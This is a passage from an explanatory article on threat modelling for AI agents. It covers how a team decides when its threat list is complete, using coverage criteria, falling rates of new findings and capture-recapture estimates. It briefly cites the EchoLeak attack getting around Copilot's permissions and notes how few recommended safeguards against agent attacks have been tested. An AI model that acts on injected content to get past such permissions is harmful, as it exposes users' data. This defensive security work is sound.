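Listing these threats would not have been enough to stop them either. Copilot already had strict permissions, according to TechRepublic, but EchoLeak got around them. For many attacks on agents, nobody knows how well the available controls work. *Agents of Chaos* counts 660 pairs in which a source recommends a safeguard against a specific attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them, and the safeguard gave strong coverage in just 32. The gaps include delayed and multi-step attacks such as MemoryTrap.

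### Deciding when to stop

A team can't prove that its threat list is complete, so it needs another way to decide when to stop looking. The simplest is to stop once it has done everything it planned to do. OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including which layers of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. For a system that retrieves documents, they should also name the document sources and access boundaries they will cover.

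The insurer could set these criteria for its threat list:

1. For each of the eight entry points, someone has answered every STRIDE question and followed OWASP's decision tree, with a reason for each threat struck out.
2. The team has traced every passage in 50 real prompts to a source on the diagram.
3. For each of the three things the assistant must never do, the team has looked for causes with and without an attacker.
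4. Every threat has a test result or the label "untested".

The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly maps 22 published red-teaming studies onto the parts of an agent to show where researchers have tested attacks. The insurer could map its own tests the same way. Its map would show many tests at the inbox and none at the brokers' uploads, a gap that is easier to notice on a drawing than in a long table.

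Coverage criteria show only that people looked, not that they saw what was there. Scandariato's students had a systematic checklist too.

A falling rate of new findings gives the team some evidence about the results of its work as well as the effort spent. If four workshops of equal length add seven, four, two and then no new threats, the team might reasonably conclude that a fifth workshop like these would add little.

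The words "like these" matter because the rate also falls when the same people run out of ideas. In the insurer's case, every change of approach has added at least one threat: two from the diagram, two from the catalogues, and one each from considering attackers, harms, tests and the model as an actor. The team should therefore change the people or the method before it takes a session with no new threats as a sign that the list is nearly complete. A sensible rule might be to stop after two sessions in a row, with different participants and starting points, add no threats. The count starts again whenever a change to the system triggers a new cycle.

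### Estimating what both teams missed

Unlike either rule, capture–recapture gives the team an estimate of how many threats it has missed. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. Software engineers borrowed it to estimate how many faults remain after two reviewers have inspected the same document or program.

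Suppose two teams model the same system separately. One finds 18 threats and the other finds 12, with 9 in common. The second team found 9 of the first team's 18 threats, or half of them. If it was equally good at finding all the other threats, its 12 threats are about half of the total, which must then be about 24. In general, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the number in common,

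estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 18 × 12 ÷ 9 = 24.

Together the teams found 21 different threats (18 + 12 − 9), so about three of the estimated 24 are missing. By the same estimate, the first team found 75% of the threats (18 of 24) and the second found 50% (12 of 24). Even if the method's assumptions hold, counts this small leave a margin of error of roughly five threats, so the total could be as high as 29.

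The method assumes that the system stays the same, that the teams work independently, that all threats are equally easy to find, and that someone can tell when two descriptions refer to the same threat. Teams that use the same catalogues are not independent. If both teams work through OWASP's lists, both will find the threats on them, which increases the overlap. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate falls.

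The effect can be large. Suppose 8 of the 9 shared threats came from a catalogue both teams used. Apart from those 8, the first team found 10 threats and the second found 4, with only one in common.

| | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All threats together | 18 | 12 | 9 | 24 |
| Threats from the shared catalogue | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All other threats | 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

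Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 48 threats, twice the original figure, which would mean 27 are missing instead of three. The figure of 48 is very uncertain, since it depends on a single shared threat. But it shows how two teams can appear to have found nearly every threat when their findings overlap mostly because they used the same catalogue.

Two teams will also tend to miss the same threats. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scores 16 security frameworks against its list of 193 threats. The best, from OWASP, gives at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of them, and MITRE ATLAS does so on 52.8%. Two teams that relied entirely on OWASP's framework would have little help with the remaining third, and they couldn't detect that gap from the overlap between their lists. Similarly, an automated tool isn't independent of a human team if it uses the same catalogues,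 as ThreMoLIA may do.

Obvious threats lower the estimate, as catalogues do, because both teams find them and neither finds the obscure ones. The estimate can also be pushed up. If one team starts from attackers and the other from harms, they may share few threats because they were looking for different things. With 3 in common instead of 9, the estimate would be 72. It would also rise if the person comparing the lists failed to recognise the same threat in different words.

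The insurer can reduce these problems by giving both teams the same diagram and format for writing threats, keeping them apart until both have finished, and having them record where each threat came from. It can then make a separate estimate for threats that did not come from a catalogue. If the teams shared a catalogue, an estimate far above the number of threats found is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate close to that number is only weak evidence that they can stop.
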